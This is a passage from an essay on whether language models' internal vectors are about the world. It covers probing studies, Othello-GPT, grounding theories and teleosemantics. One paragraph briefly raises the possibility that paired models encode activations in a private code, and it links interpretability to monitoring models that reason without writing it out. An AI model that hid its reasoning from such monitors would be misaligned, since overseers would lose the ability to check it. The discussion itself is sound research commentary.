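|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial terms | 64% | 65% | 21% |
| Compass directions | 60% | 61% | 9% |
| Colours | 34% | 36% | 13% |

Rotation did not lower performance, so memorised codes can't explain the results. The scoring was lenient, since it accepted plain "red" for "deep tuscan red", but the same rule applied in the random condition. Smaller GPT-2 models did much worse, scoring at most 19% on colours.

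GPT-3 evidently arranged colour words well enough to match new ones to RGB codes from a few known pairs. However, the prompt supplied those pairs, and RGB codes are themselves text. The experiment therefore shows that someone could easily connect GPT-3's colour words to colours, but not whether they were connected already.

More recently, two studies from 2025, by Engels and colleagues and by Modell and colleagues, found that language models arrange concepts such as hues, weekdays and months in circles. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), who cite both studies in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, call the colour wheel a form of "perceptual grounding". The shape alone is weak evidence for this, because a circle of musical notes has the same shape as a circle of hues.

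### Maps and dates

In the best-known probing study, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran six sets of names through Meta's Llama 2 models and trained linear probes to recover each item's coordinates or date. The table gives the results for the largest model (70 billion parameters) at a layer 60% of the way through. R² is the share of the variation that the probe accounts for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

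| Names | Number | Example | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | Caspian Sea | 0.91 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | Fenway Park | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Borden Avenue Bridge | 0.36 |
| Historical figures, by year of death | 37,539 | Cleopatra | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books, by release date | 31,321 | "Bohemian Rhapsody" | 0.89 |
| *New York Times* headlines, by date | 28,389 | a report on the hajj | 0.75 |

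Nonlinear probes did only slightly better than linear ones, scoring 0.93 for places in the world. Larger models did better than smaller ones. Adding a question about the location before a name made almost no difference, but adding ten random tokens noticeably worsened the results.

Gurnee and Tegmark raise a serious objection to their own result. Suppose the model has no map, only a separate feature for each country. A probe could give the feature for France weights equal to the coordinates of central France, and do the same for every other country. It would place Paris and Marseille at the same spot but still score well on a map of the world. All the geography would then come from the true coordinates used to train the probe.

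To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose estimated locations were closer to its true location than its own estimate was, so guessing would score 0.5. For countries the probe had never seen, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe usually put them in the right direction relative to other countries, but not in the right position. For boroughs of New York, the error rose from 0.26 to 0.43, which is not far from guessing. Gurnee and Tegmark consider the test weak evidence that the model has its own map and that the probe has to learn to convert it into latitude and longitude. They acknowledge that features for regions that cross national borders could produce the same result.

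*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) applied a more flexible probe to the same data. A normal linear probe assumes that the model stores the year itself. The new probe searches for functions of the year, or of a location, that a linear readout can recover from the activations, so it can detect dates that lie along a curve. In the smallest Llama 2 model, it found a curve of release dates for songs, films and books, and a similar structure for places in the US. This method comes closer to describing the model's own coordinates, but it still tests what researchers can decode.

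There is also some evidence that a language model uses its information about dates, at least to complete sentences about them. Gurnee and Tegmark found one neuron in the smallest Llama 2 model whose activity tracked release dates. They gave the model prompts ending with the statement that a work "was written in 19", fixed the neuron's activity at different values, and checked which digit the model predicted next. Changing the neuron's activity could change the predicted decade for all three works they tried, a song, a film and a book.

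### Why word counts also produce maps

Gurnee and Tegmark present their results as evidence against the idea that language models learn only "an enormous collection of superficial statistics". But simple statistics can also produce maps. They cite a 2009 study by Louwerse and Zwaan that recovered the rough positions of cities from how often their names occur together. In 2012 Louwerse and Benesh did something similar for Middle-earth, using *The Lord of the Rings*. Gurnee and Tegmark reply that the studies of real cities covered only a few hundred well-known places and found fairly weak correlations. This is a fair point about accuracy, but after the earlier studies it is not surprising to find a map at all.

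Karkada and colleagues have now worked out mathematically why this happens. They start from the link between dot products and pointwise mutual information (PMI). In the simplest version, each word has a single vector and the vectors have enough dimensions, so that

wᵢ · wⱼ ≈ PMI(i, j)

Next, they assume that the PMI of two words for times depends only on the interval between them, so January is as strongly associated with February as June is with July. They call this translation symmetry, and it is roughly true of Wikipedia.

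An invented example with four seasons shows what follows. Suppose each season has a PMI of 1 with itself, 0 with the seasons next to it, and −1 with the opposite season:

| | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| spring | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| summer | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| autumn | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

If the dot products equal these numbers, every vector has length 1, neighbouring seasons are at right angles, and opposite seasons point in opposite directions. The only arrangement that fits, apart from rotations and reflections of it, puts winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). The seasons are then evenly spaced around a circle in the right order.

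With twelve months the table is larger, but each row is still the row above it, shifted along by one place. Any table like this can be broken down into waves, so the vector for month t is

w(t) = [a₁ cos(2πt/12), a₁ sin(2πt/12), a₂ cos(4πt/12), a₂ sin(4πt/12), …]

The first two numbers trace a circle once a year, and the next two trace one twice a year. The size of each wave depends on how quickly co-occurrence falls with distance. In Wikipedia it falls roughly exponentially, so the slowest waves are the largest, and the faster ones add ripples to the yearly circle.

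Historical years do not repeat, so the same reasoning gives an open curve instead of a circle. Places vary in two dimensions, which gives waves that run across the map. A linear probe can recover a date or a latitude because waves of different lengths can add up to nearly a straight line. Karkada and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as the probe can use more waves. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other kinds of symmetry and uses it to explain why some language models arrange objects in the night sky on a sphere.

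Karkada and colleagues trained word vectors on 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia and compared them with activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. Both the vectors and the activations had roughly the predicted shapes for months, years and the 48 contiguous US states.

Some patterns in the vectors come from the text rather than from the things it describes. The curve of years in the Wikipedia vectors has kinks at the two world wars, which many articles discuss. In Gemma, 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations because its tokenizer splits years into digits. One of the strongest patterns among US states separates those with two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest.

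All this suggests that the maps are only a by-product of word counts, but another experiment complicates the picture. Karkada and colleagues erased the information about which months occur together by resetting every pair of months to the level expected by chance. The circle survived, because other words also depend on the season. "Ski" goes with "December", and "beach" with "August". Ten highly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, while the words "one" to "seventeen" were no help. Karkada and colleagues explain this with a hidden variable t, the time of year, which makes a word more likely near its own season tᵢ:

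P(word i | t) = P(word i) × (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

Here g peaks at zero and decreases on either side. Averaging over the year gives co-occurrences that depend only on the gap between two words' seasons, which is the symmetry assumed at the start of the derivation.

So the statistics explain the circle, and the seasons largely explain the statistics. Gurnee and Tegmark's contrast between superficial statistics and a representation of the real world is therefore misleading, since a vector could be both. The derivation still rules out a common argument from these maps, that a model could have one only by going beyond patterns in text. A cause outside the word counts also doesn't guarantee a real place for the vectors to be about. The map of Middle-earth has such a cause in Tolkien's geography, but Middle-earth doesn't exist.

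However, the derivation may not explain everything Gurnee and Tegmark found. It applies to word vectors, and the tests covered the months, the years and a few dozen states. Most of the 39,585 places in the world dataset are much more obscure, and a language model often builds its activation for a name from several tokens.

### The Othello experiments

Word counts are less useful for representing something that keeps changing. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) studied one such case, the position in a game of Othello, in *Emergent World Representations*. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can therefore change colour many times, and working out its current colour requires following the whole game.

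Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small eight-layer transformer, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "E3, D3, C4". Its vocabulary was the 60 squares where players can move, and it was never given the rules or shown a board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, down from 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it. That network still made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time.

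They then used probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) off the activations. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on 140,000 or so championship games* | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on 20 million random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

*A fifth of these games were held back for testing.

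On the untrained control network, a nonlinear probe is no more accurate than a linear one, so the low error of 1.7% must depend on something the network learned.

Li and colleagues next tested whether the network uses this information. If the probe read square E6 as white, for example, they adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe read E6 as black and every other square as before. Later layers draw on activations from earlier moves, which still carry the original position and partly undo the change, so the researchers repeated the adjustment at every later layer. Flipping a disc changes which moves are legal. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes how the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, although it had received the same list of moves.

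This is much stronger evidence than decoding alone. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the network to someone who calls out legal moves and is found to have been tracking the game with two kinds of seeds arranged in a grid. The comparison is helpful, but anyone can see that the seeds are laid out like the board, whereas the position in Othello-GPT was visible only through a probe, and the first probes used the wrong labels.

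Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work well if they classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or "yours" and white is to move. No weighted sum can express that rule, which is why earlier linear probes for black and white did badly. With the new labels, vector addition was enough to change the network's representation of a square and control the moves it predicted. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks some information, because the researchers may have chosen the wrong labels.

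In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the result with seven models trained on the game, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All of them learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy in a test that used no labelled examples, and the features they learned were very similar. The board may be fairly easy to extract, though, since *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer Othello-GPT.

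It is also debatable whether any of this concerns a world outside the text. A computer program generated the 20 million random games, so no physical board was involved. The list of moves completely determines the position, so a sceptic can say that the network represents a complicated property of the list. The experiments do establish that training on sequences alone can produce a network that computes a hidden state behind the sequence and uses it to make predictions. However, a text does not determine the facts about Paris in the way that a list of moves determines an Othello position.

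### Good predictions with a bad map

Othello-GPT both predicted moves accurately and represented the board accurately, but a model can predict well without an accurate representation of its domain. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions from taxi journeys in New York. The models almost always proposed legal turns, but when the researchers reconstructed a street map from the models' answers, it contained many streets that do not exist, including some that would have to pass over others.

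The tests check whether a model allows the same onward journeys after two routes that end at the same junction, and different ones after routes that end at different junctions, as a model with a coherent map should. Checking only the next turn misses many failures, because many junctions allow the same next turn. The taxi models failed these tests and also performed badly on detours, where a good map would have been most useful.

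Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello models and found that those trained on random games had a much more coherent model of the board than those trained on championship games. Li and colleagues' probes fit this finding, with error rates of 1.7% for random games and 9.4% for championship games. Good players avoid most legal moves, so their games contain less evidence about the rules. Ordinary text is more like the championship games, since people write about what interests them and leave out most of what is true.

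These networks were far smaller than current language models, so the results are poor evidence of how a system like Claude represents New York. But they do show that a model may lack a coherent map even if its predictions are accurate or a probe recovers most of a map from it. It might represent some streets accurately and others incoherently, and use rules of thumb that hide the difference in ordinary use.

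### Reading activations as text

A probe can find only what its designers thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this limit in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by translating activations into ordinary sentences. They trained two copies of a language model, one to describe an activation and the other to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewarded the pair when the rebuilt activation was close to the original. In three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training. They could include, for instance, a user's occupation that the model had inferred from context.

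This training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true to the model's workings. The two copies could in principle use words as a private code, or the first could add plausible details that don't make the reconstruction worse. The researchers therefore checked their case studies with other methods. The reliability of methods for interpreting activations matters for monitoring models. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly.

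Even a perfectly reliable translator would not settle whether a model's activations are about the world, because the translator is another language model. If it rendered an activation as "the capital of France", someone who doubts that the first model's vectors refer to Paris would have the same reason to doubt that the translator's do.

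## Senses of grounding and the conditions for worldly content

Probes and interventions reveal a lot about what a language model's vectors do, but not what would connect a vector to a city. Researchers usually call this connection "grounding", but they also use the word for several other things. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five senses of the word and argue that only one matters for whether a model's vectors are about the world.

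### Five kinds of grounding

| Kind | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | a representation and the thing it is about | the word "Paris", or a map of Paris, and the city |
| Sensorimotor | a word or concept and sensory or motor representations in the same system | "football" and representations of kicking, the look of a pitch and the sound of a ball |
| Relational | a word and other words | "bachelor" and the words "unmarried" and "male" |
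| Communicative | two speakers' interpretations of a conversation | a listener asks a speaker to repeat a garbled remark, so that both take it the same way |
| Epistemic | words and a store of information | MYCIN, a 1970s medical program, checked a patient's symptoms against its rules about blood infections |

A system can have some of these kinds of grounding without the others. Word vectors provide relational grounding, because they record how words are related in use. A chatbot that looks up answers in a database has epistemic grounding as well. Two researchers can therefore agree on all the facts about a model but disagree about whether it is "grounded", because they are using the word in different senses.

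### The argument by elimination

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic grounding all connect representations to further representations, so only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem of symbols being defined only by other symbols. If "football" is connected to a mental image of a pitch, we still need to know why the image is of a pitch. If it is of a pitch because it resembles one, then the resemblance provides the link to the world. Two speakers who agree on what they mean by "dog" rely on whatever already connects their thoughts to dogs, and MYCIN's rules about bacteria are themselves made of symbols.

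Coelho Mollo and Millière allow one exception, for logical words. Someone who can infer "Paris is old" and "Paris is large" from "Paris is old and large", and the longer sentence from the two shorter ones, may have grasped everything "and" means, since the word doesn't refer to an object. If a language model learns these inferences from text, its representation of "and" might be as meaningful as any could be. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this exception covers very few words. The set could be somewhat larger, since some philosophers also deny that number words refer to particular objects, but it won't include "Paris" or "uranium".

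Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument by elimination is convincing but achieves less than it seems to. They define referential grounding as whatever makes a representation hook onto the world, so it was bound to survive the elimination. The argument establishes what a solution has to do but does not yet provide one.

Cojocariu accepts the elimination but thinks that referential grounding has the same problem as the other four. On this view, anyone who specifies what referential grounding consists of has only produced another description in language, not the connection itself. But the same objection would apply to an account of anything. An account of digestion can be correct even though it doesn't digest food. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise need a correct account of the connection and a reason to think that language models have it.

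### Harnad on direct grounding

Harnad skimmed the first version of the paper and responded on his blog, Skywritings, in *Vector Grounding?* (2023). He agreed that the problem is about words and their referents, but said that Coelho Mollo and Millière had missed the difference between direct and indirect grounding. A word is directly grounded for people who can recognise and handle the things it refers to, as most of us can with apples. Other words can be grounded indirectly, through definitions. His work on dictionaries suggests that someone with about 1,000 directly grounded words could learn the rest from definitions alone. Blind people can learn about colour from sighted people in this way, because they connect what they hear to their own experience of other things. A model trained only on text has no directly grounded words to start from, though Harnad thinks a robot might acquire some.

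This version of sensorimotor grounding is stronger than the one Coelho Mollo and Millière reject. Theirs links a word to a sensory representation inside the system, whereas the ability to identify apples and pick them up is a relation to actual apples. But this ability alone doesn't explain error. If someone picks up a wax apple, we need a reason to call it a mistake rather than evidence that their word "apple" also covers wax apples.

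Harnad argues that grounding can't be entirely indirect, because that would be circular. He is right about the circularity, but a language model's connection to apples isn't entirely indirect, since it runs through text to people who have handled apples. The disagreement is about whether the direct connection has to be in the same system as the indirect one. Harnad thinks it does, because he is asking whether words mean anything *to* the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière are asking whether the model's states are about apples, which may have a different answer.

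### Do models only borrow grounding?

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models get around the grounding problem rather than solve it. People have already connected their words to things through perception, action and social practice, and models use what those people wrote. On this view, a model learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France" without learning that Paris is the capital. It inherits the structure that human grounding gave to the text but isn't itself grounded.

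They support this with a diagram of two routes from a question to claims about the world. A person consults documents and interprets them, and can also experience the world directly. A model turns a prompt into an output, which a person then interprets. For a person in situation h, P_AI(h) is the set of claims that someone would read off the model's output, and P_human(h) is the set that a well-placed person could draw from reliable documents. The model's answer is sound if

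P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

One sense of grounding requires every claim in a model's answer to be available from its source documents. An airline chatbot that invents a refund policy fails this test, but one that repeats a mistake in the documents passes, because the test compares the model with human sources and not with the world. The test may be a good measure of reliability, but it doesn't show what the model's internal states are about.

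The diagram doesn't settle that either. It has an arrow for experience from people to the world and none for the model, but the framework assumes this difference and doesn't establish it. Floridi and colleagues therefore have to rely on their account of how people learn, which includes reading documents among the ways someone's concept of Paris becomes causally connected to the city. If reading does this for a person, they need to explain why training on the same documents doesn't do it for a model. They could follow Harnad and say that a human reader already has direct connections to build on.

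Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that models depend on people, but they define intrinsic content in a way that allows it to be inherited. They would group a model's states with spoken sentences, whose content derives from other representations, rather than with basic representations such as those of edge-detecting cells.

### Information and error

To find out what referential grounding requires, Coelho Mollo and Millière turn to theories of content that philosophers developed for brains. These theories try to explain how meaning arises in the first place, so they can use only ingredients that don't already have meaning. In the published version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for a state to be about something in the world:

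1. The state carries information about the thing because of suitable causal relations between them.
2. A history of selection has given the state the function of carrying that information.

Smoke meets the first condition, because fire causes it. Edge-detecting cells meet it too, through a longer causal chain that includes light and the eye. However, every effect carries information about its causes, so if that were enough for representation, representations would be everywhere. Most theories therefore also require a system to use the information, as an animal does when it runs from the smell of smoke.

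Information also can't explain error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a strict kind of information that the philosopher Fred Dretske called indication. A state R indicates a condition C if, given suitable background conditions,

P(C | R) = 1

A state that indicates a fly in this sense never occurs without a fly, so it can never be wrong.

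A looser definition doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the frog's state has occurred 100 times, 95 because of a fly and 5 because of a bee. The probability of a fly, given the state, is 0.95, so the state doesn't strictly indicate a fly. If we lower the threshold to 0.9, "fly" qualifies, but "fly or bee" also qualifies, with a probability of 1, so the frequencies give us no reason to prefer "fly".

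A state can also be about something that is usually absent when the state occurs. Missing a predator can be fatal, while a false alarm does little harm, so an animal may do best with an alarm that is usually wrong. The alarm therefore can't be about whatever most often sets it off.

### How functions make error possible

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping explains why animals still have hearts, because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Pumping is therefore the heart's function on the most widely held theory of biological function. In general, the selected function of a trait or state is the effect that explains why evolution, learning or training preserved it. A heart that has stopped pumping still has the function of pumping, so we can say it has failed.

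Teleosemantic theories derive a representation's content from the function it was selected for. In this view, edge-detecting cells represent edges because evolution preserved them for carrying information about edges. When such a cell fires at the missing edge in the Kanizsa illusion, its response is an error because the cell fails to perform its function. Similarly, a predator alarm is about predators because the few occasions when a predator was present explain why the alarm exists, even though false alarms may be far more common.

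Several of these theorists count some kinds of learning as selection, so a state can acquire its function within one individual's lifetime. In principle, training could therefore give functions to the states of a neural network. It would take a separate argument to show that training gives a language model's states the function of tracking the world.

Philosophers of cognitive science disagree about these ingredients more than Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest when they report broad agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ruth Millikan, one of the founders of teleosemantics, denies that any system has the function of producing states that correlate with things in the world. She considers the correlation a side effect of the system working properly, like the sound a heart makes. In her theory, the function that matters belongs mainly to the systems that use the representation.

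Another dispute within teleosemantics is especially relevant to language models. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them up into water with more oxygen, where they die. The tiny magnets have then misrepresented the world if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but they have represented it correctly if their function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field. The bacteria's evolutionary history doesn't easily settle which function the magnets have, because the bacteria found the right sediment by following the field.

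Dretske suggested that a creature represents the more distant thing only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. Barry Loewer replied that the creature can learn only a limited number of ways, because learning ends when it dies.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think such worries about exact content are misguided if theories of content are treated as scientific explanations. That may be reasonable for bacteria, where little depends on the answer, but it is less reasonable for language models. A model tracks Paris by tracking text about Paris, so choosing the nearer or the more distant thing as the content means choosing between the text and the city.

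### Information about the world in text

The first condition looks easy for a language model to meet, because the people who wrote its training text live in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière say the text bears the world's "imprint". The seasonal words in Karkada and colleagues' experiment are an example, since "ski" appears with "December" partly because of when it snows.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also appeal to iconicity, a resemblance between the form of language and what it describes. "Veni, vidi, vici" lists Caesar's actions in the order in which they happened, and "If you study hard, you will pass the exam" puts the condition before the result. Iconicity adds little to their case, because "You will pass the exam if you study hard" means the same thing in the opposite order, and even a perfectly iconic sentence would reveal only the order of Caesar's actions, not what he did. They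 don't need iconicity anyway, because one thing can carry information about another without resembling it, as smoke does about fire.

A better argument compares models with people who know about something only from others. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think and talk about it. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière add the examples of quarks and ancient cities. They conclude that a representation can be about something even if it relies on a long chain of other people, and that a language model can be another link in such a chain.

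Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), also argue that the causal chain between a thing and the state that represents it can be long. Cats cause people to write about cats, and this text causes a model's activations. They add that the thing represented doesn't have to cause the state. A barometer carries information about a coming storm because a fall in air pressure affects both the barometer and the weather. Text about the future can carry information in the same way. Next year's eclipse can't have caused an almanac's prediction of it, but both depend on the movements of the Earth and the Moon.

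The uranium example shows that someone can think about a thing without direct contact with it, but not that a system could think about things without direct contact with anything. People who read about uranium have already handled metal and stones, and they use this experience to make sense of what they read. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge in the blog post that a model's complete dependence on other people is a substantial difference from the biological case. No example of human testimony can show that this difference doesn't matter, because every human has had some direct contact with the world.

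### Words without their referents

Smoke is good evidence of fire because it seldom occurs without fire. But Williams points out that words often occur far from their referents, since people talk about things that are absent, past, possible or fictional. He calls this a significant hurdle for the idea that a model's states carry information about coconuts by correlating with the word "coconut", though he doesn't claim it is decisive.

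This is a good objection to the simplest version of the idea, because the word "coconut" in a text is poor evidence that a coconut was near the writer. But text can carry information about what coconuts are like even if every writer was far from one. If coconuts were soft and grew underground, people would write different things about them. Writing about dragons has regular patterns too, however, so a theory still has to require that coconuts themselves helped cause the patterns in writing about coconuts.

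People also often think about things that aren't present. A friend's story about a childhood dog may remind you of your childhood cat, although there is no cat in the room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the possible solution that a representation gets its content from its role in perception and keeps it when the thinker uses it at other times. This could work for people, but a text-only model never perceives a cat, so Williams's hurdle is higher for models.

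### Ancestry and coupling

Cojocariu accepts that a causal chain runs from fires to a model's parameters, through people who saw fires and wrote about them, but he denies that this is the kind of relation teleosemantics is about. When a fly crosses a frog's field of vision, it controls the activity of a cell in the frog's eye, and the activity stops when the fly leaves. He calls this coupling. Past fires helped cause a model's parameters, but the parameters do not change when a fire starts or goes out.

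He illustrates the difference with settlers who take a language model trained on Earth to Mars. Their language gradually adapts to weaker gravity and to a world where going outside without protection is fatal. The model keeps recommending stepping outside for fresh air until someone retrains it on what the settlers write. Cojocariu compares the model to a map of Earth carried to Mars.

Ancestry and coupling are different, but reference does not always require coupling. The Romans destroyed Carthage in 146 BC, so historians' thoughts about it cannot respond to changes in the city, but they are still about Carthage. The Mars example also doesn't show that the model's states lack worldly content. A map of Earth is useless for finding the way on Mars, but it is still a map of Earth.

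The example also considers only what the model learned in training. If a settler types that the air outside is unbreathable, the model's activations change without any retraining. This links them to present conditions, though still through a person and a sentence.

Cojocariu also argues that a photograph of a cat has an excellent causal connection to the cat but doesn't refer to it. Goldstein and Levinstein use photographs to support nearly the opposite conclusion. A photograph of an identical twin represents that twin and not the other, even though it looks equally like both. Causal theories can explain why. Many people will share their intuition, so Cojocariu's example is weak evidence against causal theories. It does illustrate why Coelho Mollo and Millière need their second condition, because a causal link alone doesn't give a state the function of carrying information.

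Cojocariu could accept most of this and reply that historians can think about Carthage only because they are coupled to other things, such as books, ruins and living cities. That would bring him close to Harnad, since both would then allow indirect connections but require the same system to have some direct ones.

### What other theories of content imply

The case for worldly content would be stronger if it didn't depend on teleosemantics alone. Goldstein and Levinstein survey five conditions that different theories place on representations:

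- The state carries information about the world.
- It helps cause the system's behaviour.
- It takes part in something like ordinary reasoning.
- Its structure mirrors the structure of what it represents.
- It arose through a process of selection.

They argue that language models meet all five, citing evidence such as the Othello experiments, Gurnee and Tegmark's maps and GPT-3's colour terms. They also mention less favourable results, including the incoherent street maps reported by Vafa and colleagues. They concede that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions to some degree. They mostly set aside theories on which representation depends on conscious experience, because it is hard to know whether an AI system could satisfy them.

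The survey supports the claim that models have representations better than it supports any claim about what they represent. Jerry Fodor tried to explain how representations can be in error without appealing to history. A mule painted to look like a zebra can make someone think of a zebra, but only because zebras do, and zebras would still have this effect if painted mules didn't. Fodor concluded that the thought is about zebras because its other causes depend on that one.

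By Fodor's test, a text-only model's activations seem to be about words, which might be an unwelcome result. Paris, for example, affects the activations only through words. If those words stopped affecting the activations, Paris would stop affecting them too. But the words would still affect the activations if people had used them for another place.

Goldstein and Levinstein think that training satisfies the selection condition because it retains settings that reduce the model's errors, much as evolution retains traits that help organisms survive. They think it is irrelevant that training adjusts the settings in a helpful direction while mutations are random.

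It is harder to establish what training selected a particular state for. In *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) distinguish two kinds of evidence about a mechanism. If switching it off makes performance worse, it contributes to success now. Showing that training retained it *because* of this contribution requires evidence about its history. Similarly, stopping a heart shows what it does for the body today, but a claim about its selected function is also a claim about why hearts persisted. When Quigley and Maynard tested pretrained word vectors, they found evidence that a mechanism contributed to present performance but could not certify why training had retained it. The interventions on Othello-GPT have the same limit, since they show how the finished network uses its representation of the board.

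## Whether training selects vectors for tracking the world

A language model's states have the selected function of tracking the world only if training sometimes preserves them *because* they carry information about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider this much harder to establish than causal links between a model and the world, which are everywhere.

### Predicting tokens and describing the world

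Coelho Mollo and Millière call next-token prediction the proximate function of a language model. A prediction succeeds if it matches the text, so success at this function involves nothing outside language. Ultimate functions are the broader goals that a model achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately or solving a practical problem. When a chatbot explains how to get from Paris to Lyon by train, it produces the answer by predicting tokens, but the answer succeeds only if the trains run as described.

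A single trait can have several functions of this kind. A heart contracts, which pumps blood and so delivers oxygen. All three effects help explain why animals have hearts. So predicting text doesn't rule out a language model having a further function that involves the world.

However, not every effect further along the chain is relevant to a vector's content. Chatbots earn money for the companies that run them, but nobody would conclude that a vector for "Paris" is about revenue. To show that the vector has the function of tracking Paris, one has to show that training kept it because it carries information about Paris. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue for this from post-training, which they think is the more straightforward case, and more tentatively from pre-training alone.

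### The argument from post-training

Preference training starts with people judging which of two responses to the same prompt is better. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict these judgments. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly on the reward model, without letting it drift too far from its original behaviour. A newer method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), omits the reward model and trains the language model directly on the judged pairs.

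Coelho Mollo and Millière use a simplified case of DPO. A model can already follow instructions, and the judges compare its answers solely on which contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the judges prefer answer A, "Canberra", to answer B, "Sydney". DPO tries to maximise

log σ( β [ log (p(A)/p₀(A)) − log (p(B)/p₀(B)) ] )

Here p is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, p₀ is the probability it assigned before this training, and β controls how far p can drift from p₀. The function σ, which word2vec also uses, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

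Suppose β = 1 and the model initially gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.3 and "Sydney" 0.6. Before training, both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and σ gives 0.5. If training reverses the two probabilities, the ratios become 2 and 0.5, the bracket becomes log 4, and σ gives 0.8. Training does this by changing the model's parameters, which changes the activations the model computes in producing an answer.

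The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. Preference training is a kind of selection, because it preserves internal states that make the preferred answers more likely.
2. The judges prefer true answers, so success depends on facts about Australia and not only on patterns in text.
3. Some internal states contribute to success because they carry information about Australia.
4. Training preserves them for that reason, so they acquire the function of carrying this information.
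5. An answer that these states help to cause is therefore about Australia too.

Coelho Mollo and Millière do not require the model to be reliable. If it later answers "Sydney", a state may have failed to perform its function, just as an edge-detecting cell fails when it responds and there is no edge. They also think other common standards, such as helpfulness, involve the world. Advice on mending a bicycle is helpful only if it works on the bicycle.

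The third and fourth steps need the most support. A pre-trained model has probably already learned from encyclopedias that Canberra is Australia's capital, and from careless writers that people often say Sydney. Post-training might only make the model answer more like an encyclopedia. In that case, training has selected a general tendency, and it is less obvious that it has selected the model's internal state for Canberra.

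One reply is that a state can acquire a function after it first appears. Feathers may originally have kept animals warm, but natural selection has since preserved them in birds partly because they help with flight. Similarly, a state that arose in pre-training could acquire a new function if post-training preserved it because it helped the model give true answers.

This reply works best for facts that the judges checked. In a footnote, Coelho Mollo and Millière restrict the argument to domains where preference training emphasised accuracy. Even if no comparison was about uranium, the argument could still apply to the vector for uranium if training had selected a general mechanism for recalling facts. Similarly, a frog's cells have the function of detecting flies that none of its ancestors met. Whether post-training selects such a mechanism is an empirical question that the DPO example doesn't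 answer.

### Can a small change give a model content?

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that it would be odd if fine-tuning, "a relatively marginal procedure", made the difference between having content and lacking it. Pre-training usually takes most of the computing power, time and money. GPT-3 also outperformed earlier fine-tuned models on a range of language tasks without being fine-tuned itself. Language models' strong performance is why people wonder whether they mean anything, so Grindrod expects whatever gives them meaning to also explain that performance.

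Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that performance and content are separate. Many simple organisms have states with content, and a complex system could produce impressive results without any. This seems right, since a small part of something can determine the status of the whole, as a signature can determine whether a contract is binding.

The objection has more force when applied to a particular vector. On this account, the activation for "Canberra" might become about the city during post-training even if the activation and its role in the model's computations barely change. Anyone who bases content on history has to accept results like this.

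Post-training also matters more than it did in GPT-3's time. Coelho Mollo and Millière note in their 2026 blog post that it has become increasingly central to what language models can do. This weakens Grindrod's premise, though it doesn't show that post-training selects for truth.

### The judges' connection to the world

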